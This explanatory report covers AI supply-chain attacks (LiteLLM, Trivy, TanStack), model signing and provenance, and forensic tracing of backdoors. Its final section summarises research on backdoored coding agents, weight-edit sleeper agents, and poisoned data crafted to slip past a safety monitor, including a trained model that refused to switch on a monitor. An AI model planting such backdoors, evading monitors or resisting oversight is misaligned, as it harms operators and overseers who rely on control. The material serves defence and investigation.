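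A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch saw this happen on his computer after a plug-in for the code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM as a dependency. He posted a public warning at 11:48 UTC. Snyk reports that 73 hijacked accounts buried the warning under 88 comments in 102 seconds, and that the attackers used a maintainer's account to close it. During a compromise, reassurance from a project's official account may come from the attacker.

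### Who was not affected, and why

LiteLLM and FutureSearch identify several groups that escaped:

- **Users of the official Docker image**, because it installs fixed versions of its packages and did not draw on the malicious releases.
- **Customers of LiteLLM Cloud**, the company's hosted service.
- **People who installed from the GitHub source**, which the attackers had not changed.
- **People who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier** and did not upgrade that day.
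- **Projects with an older lock file**, which lists the exact version of every package to install.

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. An engineer could therefore install LiteLLM unknowingly as a dependency of another package. A lock file protects only the project that uses it, because someone who installs that project's published package from PyPI gets whatever versions its stated requirements allow.

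Pinning by digest keeps malware out only if the digest comes from a clean file. Snyk points out that Python's installer would have accepted version 1.82.8, because the file matched the digest that PyPI advertised. A lock file with digests from March 23 would have blocked the malware, but if an engineer had regenerated the lock file during the attack, the installer could have ended up enforcing the malicious file's digest.

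PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any package newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have blocked both versions, since PyPI removed them within hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises operators to pair it with a process that lets those through.

### How long the packages were available

Published accounts disagree about the length of the exposure by a factor of more than four:

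| Account | Time available | Quarantine (UTC) | Downloads of the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not stated | Not stated |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 13:11, counting from the first upload | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 | Not stated |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and the time it gives fits the other events of that morning. McMahon's warning came 23 minutes after the packages were gone by FutureSearch's account, and PyPI received its first malware report about ten minutes after the warning. An operator that checked only the first 40 minutes would miss most of the exposure. LiteLLM tells users to suspect any installation up to 16:00 UTC.

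The download totals do not measure the number of victims. An automated pipeline may install the same package dozens of times a day, and a download of 1.82.7 did no harm if nothing loaded the server component.

PyPI has since deleted both versions, so operators depend on their own records. An affected machine may still contain the startup file, or a background service described as "System Telemetry Service". Network logs may show a connection to the fake domain. LiteLLM advises users to remove the startup file immediately and to preserve evidence if a security team is investigating, so the team should copy the file before anyone deletes it.

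Build logs can show which version a job installed, and LiteLLM published community-written scripts to search them. The GitHub script treats a missing log the same as a log with no matches, so a clean result may only mean that the logs have expired. Its search window also ends by default at 12:44 UTC, almost half an hour before the quarantine according to PyPI's timeline. The instructions tell users to adjust the window, but someone who changed only the date could miss an infected job.

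### What the attackers took

In August 2026, two security companies published analyses of files the attackers had stolen. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and links 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, working from its own sources, counted about 434,000 files and more than 2,500 organisations.

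The Hacker News (2026) cautions that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims. CloudSEK told the outlet that each file corresponds to roughly one run of a build job and that it had not removed duplicates, so a single busy project could account for hundreds of the files. TechRadar nevertheless reported 434,000 compromised pipelines.

It is also unclear how many of the files came from LiteLLM. Hudson Rock attributes them to machines that ran the poisoned package, but CloudSEK attributes its files to the wider campaign, which had been stealing credentials through Trivy for five days before the LiteLLM releases. Much of the material comes from build machines, where Trivy normally runs, so a large share may well have come through Trivy.

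Even identifying whose file it is can be difficult. In one of Hudson Rock's examples, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the breach was at its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contain passwords and access keys but no company name, so nobody can warn the owners.

Some of the damage is confirmed. The Hacker News reports that the company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy compromise led to the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found stolen keys that still worked in August, months after the incident, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

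### Credentials that stayed valid

Replacing a credential protects an operator only if someone also revokes the old one. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing credentials, but Aqua Security later found that the team had missed some, which left the attackers with working credentials and let them return. Microsoft (2026) likewise traces the March 19 attack to access from an earlier incident that nobody had fully cleaned up.

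How the attackers kept that access is less certain. According to the security advisory in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the team revoked its credentials over several days rather than all at once, and the attackers may have used a token that still worked during that time to read the new secrets.

LiteLLM described a different sequence for March, in which its credentials leaked through Trivy and the company then replaced its PyPI, GitHub and Docker keys. Nothing in its account suggests that an earlier, incomplete key replacement had let the attackers in.

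In October, though, a key that LiteLLM had failed to revoke led to a second compromise. On October 21 the company's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's root-cause analysis. In May, someone had committed a file containing the master key for an experimental LiteLLM service to a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The team did delete the file, but the key still worked (GitGuardian, 2026).

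On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the service and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then took tokens from two engineers. The key leaked two months after the March compromise, so the October attack does not show that LiteLLM's March replacement failed.

LiteLLM had also strengthened its release process since March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company signed its images and allowed publication only from an account tied to one office laptop. But that week it had relaxed the laptop rule so two engineers could ship fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. PyPI quarantined the package in under two hours, after about 49,000 downloads.

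The altered pipeline took its source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. The company's own pipeline signed the build, so the signature did not reveal the tampering. The attacker also deleted the pipeline's run records, but the container image's build records still listed the lookalike as the source, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The image tags "latest" and "main-stable" delivered the malicious build for more than two hours. An operator that had pinned an earlier image by its digest would not have received it.

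The company published its first explanation on the day of the attack, and it was partly wrong. The company said the attacker had probably taken the tokens from an internal server's logs, and it suspected a recently patched vulnerability. Two days later, LiteLLM published the corrected account and left the original text in place with a note that parts of it were inaccurate. An investigator who had saved only the first version would have looked for a software flaw, but the attacker had used a valid key.

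## How can an operator prove which artifact was running?

To prove which model issued the weekend's refunds, the online shop has to identify the exact files it approved, then show that its servers loaded those files and used them for the refund requests. Digests and signatures work well for identifying the files. Records of what the servers loaded are more often missing, and a company that rents its model can rarely create them on its own.

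### From three files to one digest

Suppose the shop keeps its model in a folder of three files: the weights, a configuration file and a chat template, which sets how the system prompt and the customer's message are combined into the model's input. An engineer computes a digest of each file and writes the file names and digests into a list called a manifest. The engineer can then compute a digest of the manifest itself, and that one value identifies the whole folder.

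Now someone changes one byte of the chat template. The digests below are invented and shortened to eight characters. Real digests from SHA-256, a common method, have 64.

| File | Digest before | Digest after |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e04b9 | 7c1e04b9 |
| Configuration | a93f5d20 | a93f5d20 |
| Chat template | 51d8e6f3 | e20b977a |
| Manifest | 0f6ac481 | b85d31ce |

The manifest's digest changes because the manifest contains the template's new digest. An investigator who has both manifests can see that only the template differs. The engineer must always write the manifest in the same order and format, or identical folders could produce different digests. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes this step in its instructions and also suggests computing digests for portions of a file when a model is extremely large.

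A manifest protects only the files it lists. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which they treat as code they can keep editing. The attack in that paper relies on this omission and fails if the defender signs the whole release and checks it when the model runs.

The shop's servers probably request the model by a name, such as "refund-assistant:approved", which an engineer can repoint as easily as the attackers moved Trivy's tags. If someone repointed it between Thursday and Saturday, the logs for both days would show the same name for different models. Nobody can repoint a digest, so if a server requests 0f6ac481 and receives the altered folder, the folder's digest won't match the one requested.

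A digest doesn't show who made the folder or whether its contents are safe. It also offers little protection if it comes from the same place as the model, since an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the digest too.

### Signing the manifest

Signing the manifest makes it harder to replace, because an attacker would also need the developer's private key. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, puts one signature on the whole manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature goes in a separate file, so developers don't have to alter or repackage the model.

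To check a model, software first verifies the signature and reads the expected digests from the manifest. It then recomputes the digest of each file on disk, and every one must match the manifest.

The operator must also decide whose signatures to accept, since a stranger can validly sign a harmful model. Checking the signer may not be enough. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model signed by the same developer, perhaps one with a known flaw. The operator should therefore specify the expected model and version as well as the signer.

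Long-lived private keys are a weakness because a thief can keep using a stolen one until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids them. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how a developer or build job proves its identity through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. The developer or build job then signs the artifact, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The signature does not reveal where an operator got the file. If a developer uploads the same signed artifact to two registries, both copies carry identical signatures, so an investigator still needs the download log.

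Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Mihai Maruseac, head of OpenSSF's AI working group, says in the OpenSSF interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that the model-sharing site Kaggle signs models on upload and verifies them. But signatures only help operators whose software checks them, and Maruseac describes checks inside PyTorch as a future possibility and asks for volunteers to add them to tools like Ollama.

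Most ordinary code is unsigned too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits and found that 17.6% were signed. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used the family of certificates that includes Sigstore's.

### Recording how the artifact was made

A signed manifest shows that someone vouched for the files, but not how they were made. To establish how they were made, the operator needs an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this digest), provenance (this process produced it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score.

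in-toto, an open-source project, supplies a common format for these statements. Each statement identifies an artifact by its digest and attaches a claim. For the shop's fine-tuned model, a provenance attestation might record:

- **Output:** the folder with manifest digest 0f6ac481.
- **Inputs:** the digests of the base model, the support conversations and the training code.
- **Process:** the training job, its settings and the service that ran it.
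- **Signer:** the training service.

If the shop later discovers that someone planted false examples in the conversations, it can search its attestations for that dataset's digest and find every model trained on it. Maruseac describes using GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that collects attestations, for this kind of search.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how reliable provenance is. SLSA's *Tracks* explains that the lowest level of the build track only requires provenance to exist, while higher levels add protection against tampering. At Level 2, a hosted build service runs the build and authenticates the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key. Version 1.2 added a separate track for how developers write, review and manage source code (SLSA (2025)).

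A bill of materials lists an artifact's components, which for an AI system can include the base model, datasets and software packages. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The list helps an operator find affected systems quickly, but its accuracy depends on the person or program that filled it in. A signature would identify who vouched for the list but would not show that it is complete.

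Information about a model's origins is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% declared a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. A program that builds inventories from these public labels would leave the training data blank for more than nine models in ten.

These projects overlap in practice. An OMS signature, for example, contains an in-toto statement and can use a Sigstore certificate.

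| Project | What it supplies | Version or standard | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A signed manifest of a model's files | 1.1; version 1.2 was due soon in July 2026 | NVIDIA's catalogue, Kaggle |
| in-toto | A format for signed statements | Version 1 of the statement format | Inside OMS signatures |
| Sigstore | Short-lived certificates and a public log | Version 2 of the log | Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, which host software packages |
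| SLSA | Levels of assurance for provenance | 1.2 | Level 2 in npm, the JavaScript package registry |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Bills of materials | ISO/IEC 5962:2021 and ECMA-424 | SPDX is common for ordinary software |

### When a hijacked build produces valid evidence

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project. All had valid provenance attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the build service. The same attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

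SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this was possible. The attackers got their code into a cache that the release job shared with a less trusted job. When the release job ran, the code took the temporary token that proved the job's identity, then used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations were genuine because the attackers' code ran inside the process that produced them.

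The security company StepSecurity described the attestations as SLSA Level 3 in comments published in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The SLSA project disputes this. It has an interest in defending its own grades, but the details support it, since Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token. Proper isolation would have blocked this attack route, but it would not have helped if a developer had approved harmful source code, because an isolated service builds whatever it receives.

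A check for the expected builder and repository would have passed. The best warning was that both jobs that published the packages ended with the status "failure". An investigator should therefore keep the build logs as well as the attestation, and look for jobs that published something despite failing.

An operator can also have someone else rebuild the artifact from the same source on separate machines. If the result has a different digest, either the build is not repeatable or someone tampered with it. This works well for many software packages and might work for quantization, the conversion that makes a model smaller, but it doesn't work for training, which produces different weights on each run.

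A quantized model needs a check that it was faithfully converted, because the developer's signature covers only the full-size weights. Someone else converts those weights, and most people who run models on their own machines download the converted file. The person who converted it can sign it too, but that signature only shows who released the file, not that the conversion was faithful.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained a GGUF model file recorded enough to meet the paper's standard for an exact rebuild. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, at least in principle, but all 198 lacked a full record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

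They then tried to rebuild eight files from four models whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the published description, they reproduced one file exactly. After they added two missing details, the compiler's arithmetic setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched on one type of processor and five on another.

The arithmetic setting matters because some processors round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. These small differences lead the converter to store different weights. A rebuild can therefore fail to match even without tampering, so a mismatch alone is poor evidence of it. Changing one compiler setting made the outputs match in the main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested for it.

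An operator that quantizes its own models can avoid most of this trouble by recording the digests of the original weights, the calibration file and the output at the time of conversion, along with the exact recipe and build settings. Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the recorded inputs and recipe produce the file, so if the original weights were malicious, the rebuilt file will be too.

### Public logs and the eight-entry proof

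A thief who takes over a signing identity can sign an artifact and show it only to the intended victim. Public transparency logs make this harder. If operators refuse any signature that isn't in the log, the thief has to publish a record of it there, where the real owner can find it and nobody can edit or remove it.

Sigstore's log, Rekor, uses a Merkle tree so that anyone can confirm it contains a particular entry without downloading the whole log. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair. It repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains.

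Take a log with eight entries, and call their digests H1 to H8. The first round of pairing produces H12, H34, H56 and H78. The second produces H1234 and H5678, and the third produces the root. Suppose the shop's signature is entry 3 and an investigator has the entry, the root and a proof from the log. The investigator computes H3 from the entry itself, then works upwards:

| Step | Already computed | Supplied by the proof | Result |
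|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H3 | H4 | H34 |
| 2 | H34 | H12 | H1234 |
| 3 | H1234 | H5678 | Root |

If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log. The proof needed three digests and none of the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log with about a million entries needs 20. Altering entry 3 would change H3 and every hash computed from it, including the root.

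*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) uses the same structure to protect logs of how a training run handled each data sample. Anyone with one record and its proof can check that nobody has edited the record since the developer published the root.

An inclusion proof can be trusted only if the root can, and a dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show different roots to different people. Independent witnesses can guard against this by signing each root after confirming that entries have only been added, not changed or removed. When Sigstore released the second version of Rekor in 2025, it said it would soon build in witnessing.

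That release also changed what operators need to keep. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log returns an inclusion proof when someone uploads an entry, and users should store the proof with the artifact and its signature. The log no longer stores attestations, and signed timestamps come from a separate service. An operator that keeps only the model file may later be able to confirm a signature through the log but have no copy of the attestation it needs.

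A log entry doesn't show that the artifact is harmless, or that its owner meant to sign it. The malicious TanStack packages went through Sigstore like any other release. Public logs help most when owners monitor them for signatures they did not make.

### The deployment record

To prove which model was running on Saturday, the shop needs a deployment record that connects a digest to a particular server and period, and a way to connect each request to that record. A signed manifest, full provenance and an inclusion proof for 0f6ac481 don't show that the model was running on a server. The shop could have all three and still have run something else.

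Suppose the shop runs its assistant on two servers, and the altered template reaches them at different times:

| Server | Manifest digest | Loaded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0f6ac481 | Monday 09:00 | Friday 18:05 |
| A | b85d31ce | Friday 18:05 | Still running |
| B | 0f6ac481 | Monday 09:00 | Saturday 09:30 |
| B | b85d31ce | Saturday 09:30 | Still running |

A customer received an improper refund at 20:14 on Friday. Both versions of the model were answering customers that evening, so the request log must record the server as well as the time to identify which version was responsible. If all of Friday evening's improper refunds came from server A, the template is a likely cause, although server B may have received fewer requests.

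The digest in the record should be computed from the bytes the server loaded. A digest copied from a configuration file shows only what someone intended to run. In KServe, an open-source system for running models, servers commonly download the model from storage each time they start. Kliukovkin found that the cluster's security checks run before this download, so they can inspect the address but not the files. If someone has replaced the files at that address, the server starts normally and uses the replacements.

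Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program compute the digest and refuse to start the server if it doesn't match the expected value. The KServe community was still reviewing the design in July 2026. The check takes little extra time if the program computes the digest during the download. In tests with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, this added less than 0.1% to the time, while computing the digest afterwards, in a second pass over the disk, added 53%. The tests used a single machine, so the exact figures will vary.

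The digest check happens only once, when the model arrives. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards, and the server may restart without repeating the check. Read-only storage reduces this risk, and a careful operator would also recompute the digest periodically.

The record should cover the system prompt, tool descriptions, document index and container image as well as the model folder. Each of these affects what the assistant does and can have a digest. If the shop recorded only the weights, which nobody changed, the record would not show which versions of the other components were running.

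### Why customers of a hosted model can't do this

A company that rents its model never sees the model's files, so it cannot compute a digest of them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving the model's version as an open problem for outside investigators, because they found that unannounced updates by the provider can make earlier behaviour impossible to reproduce.

Providers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model, and customers have trouble noticing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which the answers from 11 were statistically incompatible with the published weights. This does not show that the 11 providers committed fraud, since a provider may, for example, have quantized the model to save money without thinking of it as a different model.

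Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, give a definition of what the customer is owed. For each request x, let M(x) be the range of answers the agreed model would give, with their probabilities, and let S(x) be the same for the service the customer actually receives. The service has integrity if

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

for every request in the customer's workload, where D measures the difference between the two and ε is the permitted tolerance. The bill must also match the published price for the usage. The definition compares probabilities because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

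This standard is reasonable for a purchase but weak for an investigation, because a provider could replace the weights with slightly different ones and stay within the tolerance. An investigator who wants to know whether an update caused Saturday's refunds needs to know exactly which version was running.

Customers don't need the provider's help to compare a service's answers with those of a known model. *One Token Is Enough* investigates whether single-token answers to trivial prompts can serve as a fingerprint. But a test run on Monday can't identify the model that was running on Saturday, unless the customer was already running the same test every day and kept the results. Those results could at least show when the behaviour changed.

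Stronger methods need the provider to take part:

- **Signed receipts.** *AEX* (2026) proposes adding a signature to existing services that binds each response to its request. This would settle disputes about what the service sent, but a provider could still sign a response from the wrong model.
- **Commitments to internal activity.** In a scheme from *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a compact record of the model's internal activity before learning what the customer will check. The commitment added at most 2.1% in the reported tests, but the protection assumes limits on how far a cheating provider can adapt its substitute.
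- **Secure hardware.** A protected part of the processor can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The customer then has to trust the hardware's maker and design.
- **Mathematical proofs of the computation.** These give strong assurance, but the same paper puts their cost at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of running the model normally.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that a customer could adopt alone to guard against the provider. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif states that no production system signs each output in a way that binds it to a specific model version and its training data. The draft is one person's proposal, not an agreed standard.

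Verifiable proof would combine several of these pieces. The provider would publish a digest of every model version in a transparency log, which it could do without releasing the weights. Secure hardware or a mathematical proof would show which of those versions the server had loaded. Each response would come with a signed receipt containing the time and the digests of the request, the response and the model. The receipt would also have to cover any hidden instructions or filters that shaped the response, and the customer would have to store every receipt.

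Until providers offer this, a customer can ask for a dated model version and save every request and response, along with any version identifier the service returns, though it has to trust the provider that the identifier is accurate. A customer that needs stronger evidence can run an open-weight model itself, or pay for a private deployment in an environment it controls or audits. It can then compute the digest and keep the deployment record itself, provided the contract gives it access to the files.

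## Can harmful behaviour be traced to particular training data or weights?

Suppose the online shop uses matching digests and valid signatures to prove that its servers ran exactly the approved model all weekend, but the model still paid refunds it should have refused. An attacker could have caused this by planting harmful examples in the training data or editing the weights before the developer signed the model.

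Many poisoned models contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger could be a name, a phrase or a date. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because testers don't know which trigger to include.

Backdoors are more dangerous in agents than in chatbots. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on two open-weight models and three coding-agent programs. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the poisoned model made the attacker's chosen tool call in up to 96.2% of cases. Some poisoned models also scored higher than the clean versions on standard benchmarks, so a good score doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors.

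In an example from Syros and colleagues, the agent's final reply describes only the task the user asked for, so an investigator would need the tool log to see the harmful call. In the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning also acknowledged the trigger, which could help show where in the session the trigger appeared.

Investigators have five main ways to trace such behaviour back to its source:

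| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The suspect weights and a trusted original | Which weights changed, and by how much |
| Retraining | The training data, code and computing power, and preferably saved checkpoints | Whether the behaviour disappears without certain data |
| Estimating influence | The weights and training data, and often checkpoints | Which examples probably contributed most |
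| Searching for triggers | The weights | Which phrases might activate a backdoor |
| Testing descent | Both models' weights, or answers from both | Whether one model probably derives from the other |

An organisation that fine-tuned its own model could try all five methods on the data and weights it holds, but one that rents its model has almost none of what the middle column lists.

### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

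An attacker can create a backdoor without touching the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the company's researchers did this by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, uses neurons that rarely activate and requires no retraining, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The underlying paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), reports that the attack preserves the model's normal behaviour. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

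To trace such a backdoor, the investigator should subtract the original weights from the suspect ones and look at where they differ. Searching the training data would waste time. Checking a digest can't replace this comparison, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the digest.

Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor makes large changes to a few weight vectors, each the group of weights belonging to one neuron. Suppose the shop's model has 500,000 weight vectors, and that fine-tuning shifted almost all of them by about 1% but eight moved by 60%. Those eight would be worth checking for a backdoor.

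The comparison depends on having the right original. If the shop downloaded a base model that was already poisoned, both copies would contain the backdoor, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would not reveal it. The comparison is also less useful for detecting poisoned training data, because learning from planted examples could change the weights as broadly as learning from clean ones.

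Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot anomalous edits to a model's weights when asked to inspect them, although it says reliable detection still requires the original weights. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't establish that the agents would catch edits an attacker designed to evade them. Until someone publishes those figures, an operator should treat an agent's clean report as weak evidence.

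### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

If the shop can reproduce the bad refunds, it can test checkpoints to find the first one that issues them. The data the model saw just before that checkpoint is then the main suspected cause. With 64 checkpoints, the engineers could find it in six tests by testing one in the middle, discarding half the range and repeating.

That shortcut works only if the model keeps the behaviour after learning it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception from experiments that trained backdoors into small language models. In most runs that updated all the weights of Google's Gemma model, the backdoor appeared and later faded to nothing. Testing every checkpoint takes longer but avoids this problem.

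The engineers can then retrain from the last checkpoint before the suspect data, leaving that data out. They should also retrain with it included, and run each version several times because results vary between runs. If the bad refunds appear only when the data is included, the data contributed to them. This is the most direct evidence available, but few operators could afford the repeated training for a large model trained from scratch.

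Continuing to train the suspect model on clean data is cheaper but does not reliably remove a backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack developed by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

### Estimating the influence of each example

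Retraining without each example in turn would take 200,000 training runs for a dataset of 200,000 conversations. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the results without any retraining. For a training example z and a harmful answer t, the formula is

ΔL(t) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **L(t)** is the loss on the harmful answer. It is low when the model is likely to give that answer.
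- **ΔL(t)** is the estimated change in that loss if the developer retrained without z. A large positive value means that z made the harmful answer more likely.
- **n** is the number of training examples.
- **∇L(t)** and **∇L(z)** are gradients, lists of numbers that show how the loss on t and on z would change if each weight increased slightly. The raised T means that the first list is laid on its side so the two can be multiplied.
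- **H** is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, gives more importance to directions in which the training data constrains the weights only loosely.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and 100 training examples. The gradient is (1, 2) for the harmful answer and (2, 1) for a planted example. If H⁻¹ multiplies the first weight's contribution by 0.5 and the second's by 2, the estimate for the planted example is (1 × 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 × 1) / 100, or 0.05. An ordinary example with the gradient (2, −1) scores −0.03, so removing it would make the harmful answer slightly more likely.

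For a real model, H is too big to compute in full, so engineers use approximations. It has a row and a column for every weight, which means 64 billion billion numbers for a model with 8 billion weights. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a low point of the loss, which may not be true for large models, and that removing one example changes the weights only a little.

A method called TracInCP avoids the Hessian by using saved checkpoints. Chen and colleagues built a version of it into FG-Trac, their system for recording what happens to each training example. At each checkpoint c, it multiplies the two gradients together and adds up the results:

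score(z, t) = Σ ∇L(t at c)ᵀ ∇L(z at c)

A positive score means that z pushed the model towards the answer, and a negative score means that z pushed it away. The method makes one comparison for each combination of checkpoint, answer and example. With five checkpoints, 20 bad refunds and 200,000 conversations, the shop would need 20 million comparisons, each involving every weight it chose to track. Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on an image-recognition network and a medical model that combined several kinds of data, both much easier to trace than a large language model.

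Single-example scores can also miss training examples that cause harm as a group. If an attacker plants 500 nearly identical conversations, removing any one of them changes little because 499 remain. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) addresses this by testing groups. Starting from one known error, it clusters training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It then uses an approximate method to make the model forget a cluster and checks whether that cluster contributed to the error. Clusters that did not contribute are ruled out, and the process repeats on the remaining examples.

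In tests on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers, one traceback method found nearly 97% of the poisoned training examples, and more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it is easy to tell when it has made the error under investigation. This is harder with a language model, which can express the same misbehaviour in many different words.

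### Data that is harmful only in combination

Experiments on language models in 2026 have shown that an investigator may find the training examples responsible for a harmful behaviour and still see nothing wrong with them.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset had up to 5,000 examples. A dataset failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of its examples or more than 100 in total.

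Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. One dataset contained questions and answers about a beekeeping school that interferes with its hives as little as possible. A model trained on this dataset refused to switch on a safety monitor, calling it a thought-surveillance device. According to Infobae, the assistant in each example did what the user asked, and the harmful pattern emerged only over thousands of examples.

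Claude had full access to the monitor and did not have to imitate real training data, so the experiment doesn't show how often such data would get past a developer's full defences. It does show why reading the highest-ranked examples may not confirm anything, since an investigator could rank the beekeeping examples correctly, read the first hundred and judge them all harmless.

Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data may need clean data to work. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German.

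The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or no name. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers, so the increase did not come from extra training.

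The same happened with harmful behaviour, although the effect was smaller. The researchers trained models on examples of an assistant cheating on tasks, with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%, but under a normal instruction it stayed close to the untrained model's.

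Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data teaches the model what is different about the poison. If every example is a number list for Michael, the German influence could belong to either the number lists or the name. Once the model has seen ordinary number lists for other people, only the name explains the difference. Their simple statistical model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

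Here L is the share of the trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

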